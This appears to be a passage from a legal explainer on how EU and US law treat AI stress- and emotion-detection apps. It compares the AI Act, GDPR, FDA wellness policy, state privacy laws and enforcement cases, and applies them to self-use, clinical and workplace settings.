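The Omnibus also keeps an exemption for high-risk systems already on the market before the high-risk requirements start to apply. These systems must comply only if their design changes significantly after that date, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could launch a stress app in November 2027 and sell the same design for years without meeting the requirements. Developers may need to retrain the model to correct drift, and whether retraining counts as a significant change could become an important dispute. The exemption does not affect the workplace ban.

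The duty to inform started on schedule, as the publication page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirms. It falls on the "deployer", the person or organisation that decides whether and how to use the system. A clinic that scans patients must tell everyone exposed to the system, including children, no later than the first scan. The notice must be clear and accessible. The AI Act doesn't require the clinic to explain why it is using the system, but data-protection law does.

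Breaking the transparency rules can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Telling people about a system does not make its use legal, so an employer who uses a banned stress monitor is breaking the law even if they put up a notice about it.

At least under the AI Act, someone who uses a stress-monitoring app purely for themselves does not have to warn other people, such as a partner who walks past.

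The Omnibus limits how "this Regulation", not just its high-risk chapter, applies to older high-risk systems. Read literally, this could also exempt those systems from the duty to inform. That would defeat much of the purpose of the August 2026 date, and the Commission describes the duty on its page as already applying.

### Health and biometric data in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies alongside the AI Act. It gives extra protection to sensitive data, including health data and biometric data used to identify someone uniquely. Organisations may use such data only on specific grounds, such as explicit consent or providing health care.

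The GDPR defines biometric data as data that identifies a person, but the AI Act's definition does not require identification. A face video that software uses only to estimate a pulse may therefore be biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR. Both definitions apply if the software also builds a face template to check that the person on camera is the user and not a bystander, as some software does.

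Stress is not an illness, but a stress score may still be sensitive because the GDPR's definition of health data covers any personal data related to physical or mental health that reveals a person's health status. Six months of scores shared with a therapist almost certainly count as health data, while a single reading after a run probably reveals very little.

Consent is a weak basis for employers to collect these scores, because workers may not feel free to refuse. A person recording their own stress at home is exempt from the GDPR, but a company that stores or analyses those recordings is not.

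The Omnibus makes it easier to check whether software is fair. An existing permission to use sensitive data for detecting and correcting bias covered only providers of high-risk AI systems. The Omnibus extends it to organisations that deploy those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI. They may use sensitive data this way only exceptionally, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. A clinic could use the permission to find out whether a stress detector works worse for its Black patients, but the permission does not require patients to disclose their ethnicity.

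### Wellness product or medical device in the United States

How US device law applies to a product depends heavily on what the product is for. The FDA updated its policy on "general wellness" products in January 2026, and Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) lists claims to "promote relaxation or manage stress" among those the policy covers. The agency generally does not enforce its medical-device requirements for low-risk products of this kind.

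The update also lets wearables that use optical sensors to estimate heart rate variability qualify as general wellness products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) lists the main conditions: the readings must be only for wellness, must not create a safety risk and must not replace an FDA-authorised device.

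A webcam isn't worn, but other summaries refer to "products" that sense without entering the body, so the same reasoning probably covers camera software.

An app's wording can affect whether it counts as a wellness product. According to Faegre Drinker's (2026) summary of the January guidance, a wellness product may suggest seeing a professional only if it does not mention a specific disease or diagnostic threshold. The examples below are invented.

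| Message after a scan | Likely status |
|---|---|
| "Your readings are higher than usual. Would you like a breathing exercise?" | Wellness |
| "You may want to talk to a health professional." | Wellness, if the rest of the product fits |
| "Your voice shows signs of moderate depression." | Medical device |
| "Your score suggests a change in your anxiety medicine." | Medical device |

The FDA requires no proof of accuracy for the first message. According to Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies*, the agency does not assess whether a product covered by its general wellness policy is a medical device, and coverage does not show that the product is safe or effective. "FDA-compliant" on a stress app's website could therefore mean only that the FDA never examined the app.

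Kintsugi made a specific medical claim, paid for a clinical study and closed before it obtained clearance. A company with weaker evidence can reach the market sooner by making a vaguer claim, so companies have an incentive to keep their claims vague.

### American privacy law

HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, does not cover most consumer stress apps. It mainly covers health-care providers, insurers and companies that handle data for them. State laws protect some of the data that HIPAA does not.

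The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written permission before collecting a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Stress software that maps facial landmarks may count as scanning face geometry, but software that only averages skin colour may not. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that the law does not cover face data that cannot identify anyone.

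Washington's My Health My Data Act covers consumers' vital signs, as well as health information that a company infers from other data, which could include a stress score. Companies need consent to collect more data than the requested service requires, and separate consent to share the data. The law does not protect people acting as employees.

A 2025 Illinois law on AI in therapy bars licensed therapists from allowing AI to detect clients' emotions or mental states. A therapist there could ask a client to fill in a stress questionnaire but would take a serious legal risk by using software to score stress from the client's face during a session.

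The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors, which it defines to include a "voice stress analyzer" used to judge whether someone is honest. It doesn't stop employers from using similar software to monitor well-being. The Americans with Disabilities Act might restrict such use because it limits compulsory medical examinations of employees, but it is unclear whether a stress scan counts as one.

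### Complaints, penalties and withdrawals

American regulators have acted more often over how companies handled mental-health data than over inaccurate scores. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the online therapy company BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp had promised to keep users' information private but shared email addresses and answers about their mental health with companies including Facebook and Snapchat for advertising. In 2024, the telehealth company Cerebral agreed to pay more than $7 million after similar allegations. Neither case involved stress detection, but a record of when someone is most stressed would be at least as attractive to advertisers.

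The FTC has also challenged accuracy claims. In 2016, it settled with Aura Labs, which claimed its app could measure blood pressure with a phone's camera and microphone. The FTC alleged that the readings were much less accurate than those from a traditional cuff. A company that advertises a stress app's accuracy without adequate support could face the same kind of case, even if the FDA treats the app as a wellness product.

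In 2025, the FDA sent WHOOP a warning letter about a wristband feature that estimated blood pressure. Foley & Lardner's *Digital Health Policy* describes widespread confusion in the industry afterwards and presents the FDA's 2026 guidance as a response to it. That guidance made it easier to sell such readings for wellness.

In 2022, Hungary's data-protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints for using AI to analyse emotions in recorded customer-service calls. The analysis was meant partly to find dissatisfied customers. The authority said the bank had not properly informed callers or given them a real chance to object.

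Some companies withdrew face-analysis tools on their own. After a campaign group complained to the FTC in 2019, the recruitment company HireVue dropped facial analysis from its video-interview assessments. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the emotion-inference tools in its face-analysis service, citing the lack of scientific agreement about what emotions are. The Irish Times' report on emotion-sensing patents suggests that interest in the idea remains.

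None of these cases arose because a camera had given someone a wrong stress score, but this is poor evidence of safety because such errors are hard to notice. A person who receives a low score usually has nothing to compare it with, and someone who loses a promotion may never learn that a score played a part. Makers of regulated medical devices must report serious injuries to the FDA, but most wellness apps have no comparable reporting system. A small number of complaints could mean that the products cause little harm, that few people use them, or that nobody connects the harm to the app.

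### One app in three settings

Suppose a company sells a phone app that films the user's face, estimates pulse and expression, and labels each reading "calm" or "stressed". The table shows how the main rules change with the setting, assuming that European law treats stress as an emotion.

| | Self-use | Prescribed by a clinic | Required by an employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | User has no duty to inform others; maker has high-risk duties from December 2027 | Clinic must inform patients; maker has high-risk duties | Banned, apart from narrow medical and safety uses |
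| GDPR | Company usually needs explicit consent if the scores are health data | Clinic may be able to rely on the need to provide care | Consent is a weak basis |
| US device rules | Wellness, if the claims stay general | Probably a medical device if the maker intends it to guide treatment | Wellness, if the claims stay general |
| US privacy rules | FTC and some state laws | HIPAA, plus the Illinois limit on therapists | Depends heavily on the state |

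When a person uses the app alone, its maker has most of the legal duties. In Europe, the GDPR governs how the company handles any recordings it receives. In the United States, the company can avoid FDA review by limiting the app to relaxation and stress management, but it still has to keep its privacy promises.

When a clinic prescribes a stress-monitoring app, the score may influence treatment. If the maker intends that use, the app will probably need clearance in the United States and a CE mark as a medical device in Europe. If the maker sells the app only for wellness and a doctor relies on it anyway, its legal status is less clear. That status depends largely on the maker's intention, so it may not reflect the risk to the patient, which depends on how the doctor uses the score.

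European and US law differ most on use at work. A European employer that required workers to use the app would almost certainly break the law, but no general federal law in the United States bans this. Illinois requires written permission for face scans but lets employers make that permission a condition of the job, so an employer can comply with the biometric law while leaving workers little real choice.

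An employer might pay for a stress-monitoring app, make it optional and never see the scores. The European Commission accepts emotion recognition for a worker's personal training if the results never reach human resources and cannot affect the job, but it lists assessing employees' well-being as prohibited. A private well-being app provided by an employer has features of both cases.

The Commission's concept of a workplace includes self-employment, and its exemption for personal use does not cover professional activity. A freelance designer who monitors their own stress while working could therefore, in theory, be both the worker the ban protects and the person breaking it. Regulators are unlikely to pursue such a case, but the guidelines don't clearly exclude it.

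A university counselling service provides care but is also part of an educational institution. A CE-marked device prescribed to one student for treatment could qualify for the medical exception. An ordinary stress app offered to every first-year student probably would not, even if the counsellors meant well and the students were free to refuse.
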